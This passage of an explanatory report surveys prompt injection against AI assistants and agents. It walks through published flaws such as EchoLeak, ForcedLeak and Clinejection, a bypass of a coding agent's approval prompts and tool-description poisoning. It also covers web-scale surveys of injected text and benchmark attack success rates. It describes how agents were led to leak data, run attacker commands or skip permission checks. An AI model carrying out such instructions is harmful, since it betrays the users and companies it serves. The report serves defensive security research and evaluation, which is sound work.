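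No improvement in judgement can prevent every kind of deception. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) describes an email that asks for a travel refund and states that the head of department has approved it. The email can deceive an assistant without a hidden instruction if that statement is false. An assistant that ignored all such statements would also ignore genuine approvals.

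The theorem applies when a true claim and a false one look identical to the assistant after every check available to it. The assistant must then pay both with the same probability. If that probability is 30%, it pays 30% of the false claims and refuses 70% of the true ones. The two error rates always add up to 100%, so lowering one raises the other. Using a different model, or an employee with the same information, doesn't change the sum.

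If department heads record their approvals in a system that the application can query, it can distinguish true claims of approval from false ones, and the theorem does not apply. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian expect indistinguishable cases to become more common as agents gain autonomy, but do not claim to have proved that every system will face them.

### Whether a future model could offer a guarantee

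David C writes that prompt injection "may never" be fully mitigated. In *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026) go further and claim to prove that full mitigation is impossible for a broad class of models. These models process instructions and outside text through the same internal calculations, with no unforgeable label to separate them, and those calculations also determine whether the model calls a tool.

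The proof concerns semantic-faithful control, which a model has if its decisions, such as tool calls, depend on what outside text means and not on how it is written. Any message has a practically endless number of versions, including paraphrases, translations and odd spellings, but training covers only a finite number of them. Correct behaviour on those therefore cannot guarantee correct behaviour on the rest.

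That much is convincing, but Pant and colleagues conclude that the property must fail, which does not follow. A model might behave correctly on versions it has never processed, even though nobody can guarantee that it will. The property also differs from resistance to prompt injection, since a model that obeyed every injected instruction, however worded, would satisfy the definition.

The result does not cover several designs. One processes instructions and outside text separately and lets them interact only through a restricted interface. Another keeps outside text out of the parts of the calculation that control decisions. A third leaves decisions about tools to software outside the model, which a retailer can already do with its refund function.

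Researchers have also begun to change the models themselves. A model converts each token into a list of numbers, and normally uses the same list whether the token belongs to an instruction or to data. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) applies a fixed rotation to the numbers for data tokens. The application decides which tokens count as data, so an attacker cannot change a token's status by typing a marker. In six models, the rotation raised separation scores by 12 to 44 percentage points over the same models trained without it, with little loss of usefulness in most cases.

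The rotation itself seems to be responsible. When the researchers gave injected requests the numbers normally used for instructions, the model followed them almost twice as often. But the altered models still followed some injections, and the tests covered single exchanges in which the application knew in advance which text was data. An assistant has a harder task in a long conversation. Pant and colleagues cite this design as an early example of the separation they call for, but its results show that a model can still fail to act on a label that an attacker cannot forge.

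The evidence therefore supports the claim that no guarantee exists for the models businesses use today, though it doesn't establish that a guarantee is impossible. The first claim is enough for a retailer choosing its safeguards now. If a supplier later proves that its model never obeys instructions in a customer's email, the retailer could relax some of its defences against injection. It would still need to limit refunds, because customers can lie without injecting instructions.

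## Flaws found in products and attacks seen in use

Since 2023, researchers have repeatedly found products that acted on a model's output without the checks needed where that output was used. They usually told the vendor before any known attack. Criminals have begun to use prompt injection too, but most of the injected text researchers have found on public websites is crude. The largest theft to involve a victim's own AI tool, from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October 2026, relied mainly on older methods.

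### Running what the model writes

LangChain is an open-source library for connecting language models to other software. In early 2023 one of its components, the maths chain, answered questions involving arithmetic, which models of the time often got wrong. It asked the model to turn the question into a short Python program, ran the program with Python's exec function and returned the result. If a user typed an instruction instead of a sum, the model would write a program to carry it out, and LangChain would run that program with all the application's permissions.

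This flaw is CVE-2023-29374 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, and the United States' National Vulnerability Database rates its severity at 9.8 out of 10. LangChain's developers replaced exec with NumExpr, a library for evaluating numerical expressions. A narrower tool was a sensible choice because a calculator doesn't need to open files or reach the internet, but NumExpr itself passed the expression to eval, which carries the same risk as exec. Later in 2023 the catalogue listed an attack through NumExpr as CVE-2023-39631, and NumExpr's developers added a check on what an expression may contain.

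Rich Harang, a security architect at NVIDIA, described the same weakness in two more LangChain components in *Securing LLM Systems Against Prompt Injection* (2023). One fetched information from web services, and a user could make the model send the request to a different address. The other ran whatever SQL the model wrote. Harang advised developers to treat all model output as potentially malicious, much as OWASP did that year.

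Vanna, a tool for querying a database in plain English, had a similar flaw in a less obvious place. Vanna calls the model once to write an SQL query and again to write a Python program that charts the results. It ran the Python program without checking it. *When Prompts Go Rogue* (2024), by Natan Nehorai of the security company JFrog, showed how an attacker could exploit this. Vanna reached the charting step only if the attacker's question produced a valid query, so Nehorai worded the question to make the model write a harmless query with the attacker's instruction quoted inside. Vanna copied that query into the second prompt, and the model wrote the attacker's program instead of one that draws a chart.

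A read-only database account would not have helped, because the harmful code ran in Python, not in the database. Anyone who reviewed only the SQL, the tool's most obvious output, would have missed the flaw (CVE-2024-5565). Vanna's developers responded with a guide that warns about the charting feature and tells businesses to run it in a sandbox if they offer it to outsiders. The guide protects only the businesses that follow it.

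### Searches across many products

Individual cases might reflect a few careless developers, so some researchers have searched many products for the same mistake. In *Demystifying RCE Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Apps* (2024), Liu, Deng and colleagues looked for flaws that allow remote code execution, where an outsider can run programs on someone else's computer. They wrote a program that starts from dangerous functions in a framework's code, such as exec and eval, and works backwards to check whether a user's prompt could reach them.

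The search found 20 flaws in 11 frameworks. Nineteen allowed remote code execution, and one let an attacker read and write files. The frameworks' developers confirmed 17, and 13 received CVE numbers. Liu and colleagues then tested 51 applications that seemed likely to have such flaws. They exploited 17, running code on 16 and injecting SQL into the other.

The researchers chose the 51 applications because each appeared to run code that a model had written, so the one-in-three rate, though high, does not apply to all applications built on language models. A support assistant that only displays text, for example, would not have been in the sample. The result is still useful to a business whose application runs such code, because it shows that many developers had connected a public prompt to a Python interpreter with too little protection in between.

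*Prompt-to-SQL Injections in LLM-Integrated Web Applications* (Pedro and colleagues, 2025) examines attacks on databases through chatbots. In the simplest attack, a user asks the chatbot to change or delete records, and the application runs the query the model writes. Developers sometimes forbid such queries in the system prompt, but Pedro and colleagues found wordings that got around the ban.

The indirect attack resembles stored cross-site scripting. The attacker puts an instruction in a field that other people's questions will retrieve, such as the description in a job advertisement. When another user asks the chatbot about jobs, the model reads the description and writes a query that changes an email address in the users table. The attacker can then take over that account by resetting its password. The user who asked about jobs may still receive an ordinary answer.

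The researchers demonstrated these attacks with seven models and found the flaw in five real applications, though five cases cannot show how common it is. One defence they propose rewrites each query before it runs so that it reads only the current user's rows. The authority check is then outside the model, like the customer number in the retailer's order look-up, and it still works when the model writes the rest of the query.

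### Leaks through an approved address

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their company's emails, documents and chats. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak'* (2025), by the security company Aim Security, described how an outsider could use a flaw in Copilot, called EchoLeak, to steal that information by sending one email, without executing any code.

The email addressed its instructions to the human recipient and never mentioned AI, and Microsoft's filter for prompt injections let it through. The email also covered many workplace topics, which made Copilot more likely to retrieve it. When the employee later asked about one of them, Copilot added the email to the prompt alongside confidential material. The model then followed the instructions and wrote an image link whose address contained some of that material.

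Two checks on the output should have stopped the leak. Copilot removed links to outside sites, but it recognised only the usual Markdown syntax for links and missed the alternatives. The content security policy allowed images only from approved addresses, but Aim found that some of these, belonging to Microsoft's Teams and SharePoint services, would fetch material from other sites on request. The employee's browser sent the confidential text to a Microsoft server, which passed it to the attacker.

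Microsoft rated the severity of the flaw, CVE-2025-32711, at 9.3 out of 10. It fixed Copilot on its own servers before Aim published the details in June 2025, so customers had nothing to install. Microsoft said that no customer had suffered an attack. Outsiders cannot check this, because only Microsoft could search its records across all customers.

*ForcedLeak* (2025) describes a similar leak that the security company Noma found in Agentforce, Salesforce's system for building sales and customer-service agents. Many companies have a Salesforce form on their website for enquiries from prospective customers. An attacker could put instructions in the form's description box. When an employee asked the agent to deal with the enquiry, the model would collect other customers' details and put them in the address of an image.

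Salesforce had a list of approved sites for images, but one of the domains on it had expired. Noma bought the domain for about $5 and received the data there. Salesforce regained control of the domain and, in September 2025, began enforcing a list of trusted addresses for its agents' output. A retailer that writes such a list for its portal needs to review it regularly, because a supplier's site may change hands.

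### Coding pipelines

Public software projects let anyone with an account post an issue, which is a bug report or request. Some projects now use an AI agent to sort issues, often in the same automated system that tests and publishes the software. An issue is therefore much like an email to the retailer's assistant, except that the agent reading it may have access to a shell and the project's passwords.

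In December 2025 the security company Aikido reported a group of flaws of this kind and named them PromptPwnd. *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (SmarterArticles, 2026) describes one in Google's project for Gemini CLI, a coding agent. Aikido's Rein Daelman showed that an issue containing hidden instructions could make the agent run shell commands that exposed the project's access keys, including those for Google Cloud. Google fixed the flaw within four days.

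The developers of Cline, an AI coding assistant, used an agent to sort the issues on its public project page. The agent's prompt included each issue's title, and the agent could run shell commands. In *Clinejection* (2026), the security researcher Adnan Khan explained how an attacker could write a title that made the agent install a software package of the attacker's choice.

The agent did not have permission to publish new versions of Cline, but it shared a cache (files saved for reuse) with a nightly job that did. The attacker's package could plant files in the cache that would copy the publishing credentials when the nightly job loaded them. A review of only the agent's own permissions would have underestimated the worst case, because a more privileged program relied on files that the agent could change.

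Khan reported the flaw to Cline on 1 January and published it on 9 February, after which Cline quickly removed the agent. Cline also tried to cancel its publishing credentials but left one working. On 17 February somebody used a stolen credential to publish an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line program. This version installed OpenClaw, a separate AI agent, on the computers of people who updated. Developers downloaded the version about 4,000 times in the eight hours before Cline withdrew it. According to Khan, someone else had found Khan's test of the attack and used it against Cline.

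The Cline incident is one of the clearest public examples of an injection causing harm outside a laboratory. The attacker installed OpenClaw, a legitimate program, but could have done much more harm by installing malware instead. Cline later switched its publishing system to short-lived credentials, which would limit what a thief could do with a stolen one.

Coding agents on a developer's computer usually ask permission before running a command, except for a few commands the vendor considers safe. In October 2025, Will Vandevanter of the security company Trail of Bits found that some agents checked a command's name but not its options. Certain options make a harmless program start a different one, so an agent could run almost anything through a search tool that needed no approval. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had a related flaw, CVE-2025-54795, that let malicious text inside a permitted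 text-printing command bypass the approval request. According to SmarterArticles, Elad Beber of the security company Cymulate discovered the flaw and Anthropic fixed it in version 1.0.20.

These flaws show how a deterministic safeguard can fail. The check on the command's name always gave the same result for the same input, but it checked too little. A refund function that confirmed the order number and ignored the amount would have the same problem.

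An attacker can also put instructions in a tool's description. Invariant Labs, a security company, demonstrated this in April 2025 with the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting models to tools. It built a tool described as supplying a random fact each day and connected it to an assistant that had access to WhatsApp. The tool later changed its description to include instructions about WhatsApp, and the assistant sent the user's message history to an attacker's number. The attack did not depend on approval of the malicious tool, because the user had already approved the WhatsApp tool.

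### Injected text on public websites

The cases so far come from people who went looking for flaws. Other researchers have searched the public web for injected text to find out what attackers do. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and Pellegrino, 2026) examined about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The sample covered 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites).

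The researchers compiled 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection, such as variations on telling a model to ignore its instructions, and found 27,860 matches. Many came from articles and tutorials about prompt injection. After reviewing the matches, partly by hand and partly in groups, they kept 12,075 as genuine. These were on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts, or about one page in 124,000 and one host in 87,000.

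The websites' own operators had written 81% of the injections, often in technical headers that a server sends with a page but a browser does not display. Another 18% were in material that other organisations had placed on a site, such as job advertisements. Less than 2% were in comments and other contributions from ordinary users.

The researchers then added 3,312 injections from Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected computers. They had searched specifically for injected text, so these additions provide more evidence about the injections' aims but cannot be used to estimate how common injections are. The table gives the aims of the combined 15,387 injections. Some have more than one aim, so the rows add up to more than the total.

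| Aim of the injected text | Injections | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupting or degrading the AI system, usually with nonsense output | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protecting personal or copyrighted material from reuse | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Revealing that a visitor is an AI system | 3,096 | 245 |
| Replacing the model's task, with no clear purpose | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promoting a product, source, review or job applicant | 1,521 | 139 |
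| Stealing data | 13 | 10 |

Much of this is a dispute between website owners and the companies that collect their content. A site that tells AI systems to return random numbers may be trying to spoil the data they gather. That would be a nuisance to a retailer whose assistant read the page, but it would not make the retailer pay out refunds. Khodayari and colleagues report that attempts to steal data were rare, but that these and the 157 attempts to make a system run destructive commands were mostly aimed at customer-support agents. Such agents are more likely than a search engine to have access to customer records.

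Some of the destructive commands were to delete database tables. They would be harmless in a summary but harmful if an application ran them. The 13 models the researchers tested seldom followed the injected text, and did so least often when the prompt preserved the web page's structure.

Google searched several editions of the same archive and reported similar results in April 2026. Its staff searched for known phrases, used the company's Gemini model to check whether each passage was out of place, and reviewed the results themselves. They found pranks, attempts to promote businesses, and instructions meant to keep AI systems away. One site sent AI visitors to a page that never finished loading. The few attempts to steal data looked like experiments and did not use the more advanced methods that researchers had published in 2025.

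Between November 2025 and February 2026, the number of injections that Google classed as malicious rose by 32%. Google expects attacks to become more frequent and more sophisticated, partly because AI agents now have more power to carry out an attacker's instructions. The forecast is plausible, but the percentage adds little support because Google did not publish the numbers behind it. The rise could have been from 50 cases to 66 or from 5,000 to 6,600. With only two points in time to compare, it could also be the result of one website owner copying the same text onto many pages rather than a trend.

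The agreement between the two studies is weaker evidence than it appears, because both searched Common Crawl for familiar phrases. The archive leaves out most social media and anything behind a login. It also contains no private email, which is how the EchoLeak attack reached Copilot. A phrase search would probably have missed the EchoLeak email anyway, because Aim wrote it to look like advice to a colleague. The studies therefore measure crude injections in public places, and a careful attacker has good reason to avoid both crude wording and public places.

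### Live traffic and criminal tools

Security companies can count attacks in traffic that researchers cannot access. A widely repeated figure comes from Check Point, which sells security products. SmarterArticles reports that Check Point's detections of indirect prompt injection rose fivefold between March and May 2026, to nearly 1% of all the prompts the company observed.

Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) counts detections of "longer malicious payloads", long pieces of text that its systems judged harmful. Check Point reasons that long payloads are more typical of attacks hidden in documents and web pages than of typed attacks. Its press material describes the increase in these detections as "consistent with" indirect injection becoming routine. Check Point did not trace each payload to the document or page that had contained it.

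The inference is reasonable, but a person can also paste a long attack into a chat window, and a company testing its own defences may send thousands. An improved detector would also find more attacks even if attackers had changed nothing. If the total number of prompts stayed the same, a fivefold rise to nearly 1% implies a share of about 0.2% in March, so much of the increase could come from a few busy customers or one testing campaign. A detection also does not mean that the attack would have worked. The figures do not show that one in every hundred emails from the retailer's customers will contain an injection.

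Reports from 2026 also describe criminals using and selling attack tools. Check Point Research's *Threat Intelligence News* (2026), a bulletin of 25 May, mentions phishing campaigns that use indirect prompt injection. It also reports commercial toolkits, stolen access keys for AI services, and malicious configuration files that switch off an agent's safety controls. Configuration files are especially useful to attackers because an agent may load them at the start of every session, long after the original intrusion. In August, Underhill's *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) reported that criminals were developing injection tools to use against AI agents.

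Ready-made tools let people carry out attacks without understanding the method. SQL injection likewise became easier once attackers could download programs that automated it. The reports do not show how many people use the new tools or whether the tools work against well-designed systems.

Some figures about criminal use of AI are not evidence for treating model output as untrusted. The same Check Point bulletin describes one person who used commercial AI to break into nine Mexican government agencies, with more than 5,000 automated commands. Because the attacker was using the AI, checks on the output of the agencies' own models would not have prevented the break-ins. The case is evidence for better security in general.

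### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026 thieves took about $6.3 billion in cryptocurrency from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. One step in the theft involved an AI tool that Binance had built for its own staff. AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026) reports that this could be the largest financial theft ever (the headline figure is in Singapore dollars). The FBI blamed a North Korean group, and North Korea rejected the accusation.

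Binance published its account on 3 November, and Muncaster (2026) describes the events in *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist*. In June an engineer who worked on Binance's wallets, the systems that hold and send its currency, clicked on a malicious advertisement and downloaded a tampered copy of a common programming tool. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the engineer's credentials, but the attackers had already learned who worked on the wallets.

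In September the attackers approached a second engineer with a fake job offer. After two interviews the engineer downloaded a test assignment onto a work computer, and the assignment installed malware that the computer's security software did not detect. On 20 October the attackers used that computer to get into the internal AI tool, and through the tool they took control of two more computers. One belonged to the engineer from June and the other to a third engineer, who also worked on wallets.

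The first engineer's computer held a token for deploying new programs on Binance's systems. On 29 October the attackers logged on to the third engineer's computer, used the first engineer's stolen credentials to deploy a program, and ran a script. Five wallets sent out 233 million units of the currency XRP in four minutes. Transfers of other currencies followed for nearly four hours, because suspending withdrawals did not stop every transfer. Binance froze about $2.85 billion and said it would repay its customers.

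Ori Segal, head of the security company Cybore, argues in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the only new element was the victim's internal AI tool, not the attacker's use of AI. The other steps were a tampered download, a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and an overly broad permission to deploy programs. Attackers had used all of these for years, and Segal points out that none of them required a model.

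Segal's list matches Binance's account and is a useful corrective to headlines that called this an AI hack. Segal calls Binance the first large incident in which the public record raises the question of what attackers can do with a company's own AI tools. However, attackers had already used victims' AI tools in a far smaller theft in August 2025, after tampering with Nx, a popular tool for building software. The security company StepSecurity reported at the time that the malware instructed coding assistants on victims' computers to search for passwords and keys.

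The case is limited evidence about model output because neither Muncaster nor AsiaOne explains how the tool gave the attackers access to the other computers. The attackers may have injected instructions into text that the tool read, simply asked it to do something that the second engineer was allowed to do, or used an ordinary flaw in the software around the model. Binance later rebuilt the tool and its access controls, which suggests that permissions were at least part of the problem.

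The right safeguard depends on which of these happened. If the tool had more power than the second engineer and used it on the attackers' behalf, it was a confused deputy, and checking the engineer's own permissions could have stopped it. If the engineer was already allowed to make changes on colleagues' computers, the check would have passed, and Binance would have needed to restrict that permission or require a second person's approval.

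It would also be wrong to attribute the whole $6.3 billion loss to an insecure AI tool. The thieves needed the tool, or a substitute, to get from one engineer's computer to the others, but they also needed the false interview and the deployment token. Because all of these were necessary, nobody can meaningfully divide the loss among them. To guard against false interviews, Segal advises engineers to run unfamiliar code only on a disposable virtual machine, a simulated computer that they can delete afterwards, and advises employers to promise not to punish anyone who reports a mistake made while job hunting.

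### From cases to rates

A working demonstration is enough to prove that a product has a flaw. The cases from LangChain to Cline show the same mistake recurring in software by different developers, with different sinks, over several years. A company that has connected a model to a shell or a web page can use these cases as a checklist for its own system, even without knowing how common the problem is at other companies.

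They cannot supply that number. Researchers choose products in which they expect to find flaws, and they rarely publish searches that found none. Vendors that run their software as a service can correct a flaw without telling anyone. The vendor and the researcher may also disagree about whether a flaw exists. According to SmarterArticles, the security company OX Security reported what it considered a systemic flaw in MCP in April 2026, and Anthropic, which created the standard, replied that the behaviour was intentional. A count of flawed products would include every product affected by that behaviour or none of them, depending on which company's view it followed.

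Losses are even harder to estimate. To calculate the average yearly cost of an insecure assistant, an insurer would need to know how many companies use one, how often attackers target it, how often they succeed and how much each success costs. The public record includes a few large or unusual incidents and almost no ordinary ones. A retailer that lost £2,000 to false refunds might never find out that an injection was responsible, and would have little reason to publicise it if it did.

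Because of these gaps, the problem could be larger or smaller than it appears. Few known losses might mean that attacks are rare, that safeguards work or that companies fail to recognise what happened. The uncertainty matters little to a retailer deciding whether to put a limit in its refund function, since the limit takes a few lines of code and also catches misplaced decimal points. It matters more for an expensive purchase, such as a filter that the vendor justifies with a chart of rising detections.

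## Laboratory tests of attacks and of filters and training

Unlike incident reports, laboratory tests can measure the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. In some tests, the rate was below 1% for a single attempt against the most resistant models of 2026. It can be far higher when the attacker has more tries, uses better attacks or targets a different kind of task.

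### How a test works

A test needs a simulated workplace, a legitimate task, text the attacker controls and a harmful action the attacker wants. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, describe a scenario in which a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. The attacker controls the text of one email that looks like marketing. The attacker wants the assistant to mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary, so that the user misses the deadline.

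A program scores the attack by checking whether the assistant made the harmful tool call. In most scenarios, a second judge also checks the assistant's final reply against written criteria, and the attack counts as successful only if the reply gives no hint of what happened. The researchers added this condition because users tend to read the reply rather than the long record of tool calls behind it.

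A test also has to measure usefulness, usually as the share of legitimate tasks that the agent completes. An assistant that refuses to read any email has an attack success rate of 0% but can't help with email. Researchers often also measure usefulness during attacks, because an injection can fail to achieve the attacker's goal and still stop the agent from finishing the user's work.

The retailer could run a small test of this kind on a copy of its support assistant with invented orders. Staff would send 100 ordinary emails and count how many the assistant handled correctly. They would then add injections that ask for a refund on somebody else's order, and record separately whether the model requested the refund and whether the refund function paid it. Published attack success rates mostly count the model's harmful requests, so they overstate the losses of a company whose code refuses such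 requests.

### From demonstrations to benchmarks

The first studies showed only that indirect prompt injection was possible. Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023) introduced the term in *Not What You've Signed Up For* and demonstrated the attack on Microsoft's Bing Chat, which could read web pages, and on applications they had built. Demonstrations on a few systems do not measure how often the attack succeeds, so they cannot be used to compare models or check whether a defence helps.

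AgentDojo, a benchmark that Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues published in 2024, made such comparisons possible. It simulates an office, a messaging service, a bank and a travel agency, with 97 legitimate tasks and 629 security tests that combine those tasks with injections. It separately measures the agent's usefulness with and without an attack, and the attack success rate. Anyone can run the same tests on a new model, and researchers have used AgentDojo to evaluate many defences.

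A fixed set of attacks becomes outdated, however. In January 2025 the US AI Safety Institute, a part of NIST since renamed, published tests of an agent that ran on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest attack already available for AgentDojo succeeded 11% of the time. The institute then developed new attacks for this model, and the best of them succeeded 81% of the time against the same agent. The 11% rate mainly reflected how weak the old attacks were, but a company that had read only that figure would have thought the agent fairly safe.

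The institute also repeated its attacks, since a model can respond differently to the same text each time. The average success rate rose from 57% with one try to 80% with 25.

### Public competitions

Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI systems, collects new attacks by running competitions in which it pays members of the public for attacks on models whose names it hides. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one that ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025 and covered 22 models. Entrants could use direct or indirect prompt injection.

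The competition that Dziemian and colleagues analysed covered only indirect injection, which is the greater concern for an assistant that reads strangers' emails. Over three weeks, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Some agents used simulated business tools, some edited code, and some operated a graphical interface through screenshots, mouse and keyboard.

Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Entrants found at least one successful attack on Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 main scenarios, and on Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

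These rates depend on what counts as an attempt. Entrants could try an attack, look at the agent's response and then decide whether to submit the attack for scoring. They submitted about 68,000 attacks, of which 8,648 succeeded. That is 12.8% of scored attacks but 3.2% of all attempts. Dziemian and colleagues use all attempts, which is reasonable because an abandoned attack is still an attempt. A supplier that counted only scored attacks would report a rate about four times as high for the same model.

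More capable models are not necessarily more resistant to attacks. Across the 13 models, resistance was only weakly correlated with scores on a difficult science test, and the correlation could easily have arisen by chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on that test, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 4.8% of the time against Kimi K2. The developer's training methods seem to matter more, which was also a finding of the spring 2025 competition.

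Attackers can develop an attack on one model and use it on another. The researchers reran 2,679 successful attacks on other models. The 44 that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model. None of those that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5. One template, with small changes in wording, succeeded in 21 scenarios and against nine models.

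Imitating the model's own reasoning had the highest average success rate of any tactic, 4.3%. This fits Ye and colleagues' finding that a model classifies a passage more by its style than by its tag.

Dziemian and colleagues regard their rates as an upper bound for attacks limited to a single exchange. Entrants could read the conversation before writing the injection and knew exactly which tool call to aim for, while a stranger who emails the retailer would have neither advantage. But the rates average over all entrants, including beginners, and a few skilled people produced a large share of the successes. An expert who targeted one company might therefore do better than the average entrant, even with less information.

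Gray Swan has repeated the competition with new scenarios and newer models. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the developer Reflection, lists rounds in April, June, July and August 2026, and describes a three-week contest with prizes for attacks on agents as companies deploy them. Results from deployed agents would be more useful to a business than results from a model alone, because the tests would include the software around the model.

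### A hundred tries at 1%

An attack success rate of 1% sounds low, but an attacker can usually try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and no attempt affects another, the chance that all n attempts fail is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. The chance of at least one success is therefore

```
1 − (1 − p)^n
```

If each attack attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. Reducing the success rate per attempt to 0.1% lowers that chance to under 10%, but over 1,000 attempts it is again about 63%.

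Real tests rarely match the formula. The table compares its predictions with measurements from three sources. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results for strong attacks in an earlier Gray Swan benchmark. The technology news site VentureBeat reports figures for Claude Opus 4.6 operating a graphical interface. Anthropic gives figures for Claude Opus 5 in a coding test with 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios.

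| Model and test | Success per attempt | Attempts | Predicted chance of at least one success | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, strong attacks | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5, strong attacks | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | Over 99.9% | 78.6% |
| Opus 5, coding, no injection filter | 2.68% | 200 | 99.6% | 67.5% |

The formula overestimates because it treats every scenario as equally difficult. Suppose that attacks succeed 2% of the time in half of the scenarios and never in the other half, for an average of 1%. After 100 attempts, the attacker will have succeeded at least once in about 87% of the vulnerable scenarios. That is 43% of all scenarios, while the formula predicts 63%. A company that knows only the average cannot tell whether its own system is in the vulnerable half.

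Attack attempts can also depend on each other in ways that help the attacker. People learn from failed attempts, so their tenth attack may be better than their first. An attack that has worked once tends to work again. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks against the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked a second time. An attacker might need hundreds of attempts to find the first attack that works on Opus 4.5, but only two more to succeed again by reusing it.

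An attacker can also spread the attempts over many victims, such as by sending the same email to a thousand inboxes, as Anthropic points out. At a 1% success rate per inbox, that would compromise ten assistants on average, and none of the thousand companies would notice more than one suspicious message.

The retailer can make repeated attempts harder, for example by suspending a customer's access to automatic refunds after three refused requests. This would work less well against emails from new addresses, which cost an attacker almost nothing.

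### Results for the models of 2026

Developers publish many of their injection results in system cards, the test reports they usually release with a model. In September 2026 Anthropic gave results for Claude Fable 5.1 on a benchmark of 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios. Gray Swan had built the benchmark from its competitions, choosing attacks that had worked on several models.

| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
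|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

The best model from another developer, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, had a rate of 9.2% after 15 attempts. Most of the others had rates between 24% and 53%. Gray Swan tested the Claude models without Anthropic's injection filters, while the other models may have had extra safeguards, so the conditions probably did not favour Claude. But Anthropic chose which results to publish. It left out models that entrants had attacked in the recent competitions, arguing that attacks written for a model make it look worse than its rivals.

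Attack success rates also vary by task, which an average doesn't show. After 15 attempts, attackers had succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 4.1% of cases with a graphical interface, 0.3% in coding and none with ordinary tools. An assistant that calls a refund function is using ordinary tools, while one that clicks through the retailer's website as a customer would is using a graphical interface. VentureBeat reports the same pattern for the earlier Opus 4.6, which resisted all 200 attempts in a coding test but failed to resist 17.8% of first attempts through a graphical interface.

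An unchanged model can score differently when the benchmark changes. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported that attackers succeeded against Opus 5 in 2.0% of cases after 15 attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark. The figure was 4.8% in the September results, after Anthropic had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to its report. A retailer comparing two suppliers should check that both used the same version of the benchmark.

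The ranking of the models can also change from test to test. For another coding test, Gray Swan trained an automated attacker against older Claude models and then ran it, unchanged, against newer ones. The attacker succeeded in 9.26% of attempts against Fable 5.1, the best performer in the table above, and at least once in 31 of the 40 scenarios. When Claude Sonnet 5 was allowed to reason before acting, the attacker succeeded in 0.3% of attempts against it and at least once in seven scenarios. Anthropic notes that this attacker had more practice and more tries than a real one would usually have. However, an attacker trained against Fable 5.1 itself, rather than older models, might do better still.

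Opus 5 resisted attacks much better than Opus 4.8 in one test without safeguards, according to Anthropic's card for Opus 5. When both models reasoned at length before acting, attacks succeeded 31.5% of the time against Opus 4.8 and 3.70% of the time against Opus 5. Without that reasoning, the rates were 17.8% and 4.30%, so longer reasoning made the older model easier to attack and the newer one slightly harder. Dziemian and colleagues found that reasoning also helped Kimi K2 a little. Because the effect varies by model, a company cannot assume that turning on reasoning will protect it.

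The headline about browsers in The Decoder's article refers to a test of 129 scenarios in which no attack on Opus 5 succeeded. The article credits this result to the model as it runs in Anthropic's own software, so a business that builds its own browser agent would have to test that agent itself. Even if the 129 scenarios were a random sample of the attacks a company will face, which they are not, a true success rate of up to about 2.3% would be compatible with no successes.

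Claude Opus 5.5 followed later in September. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that it performed as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test in the card, but refused malicious requests from its user less often than the other models in the comparison. Resisting a stranger's hidden instruction and refusing a bad instruction from the user are different abilities, and a retailer that lets customers talk directly to its assistant needs both.

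OpenAI's results show a similar gap between kinds of attack. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports low failure rates when the attacker typed directly to the model, but higher ones when the attack arrived through tools and outside content. A supplier that quotes only the results for typed attacks has not told the retailer how well the model resists attacks in email. In the competition data, Google's models improved between generations. The attacks that Dziemian and colleagues reran succeeded 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% of the time on Gemini 3 Pro.

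### Marking outside text

Model-level defences help a model resist or detect injected instructions. The simplest is to mark outside text so the model can recognise it. Hines, Lopez and colleagues at Microsoft tested three ways of doing this in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (2024). In each, the system prompt explains the marking and tells the model not to follow instructions in the marked text.

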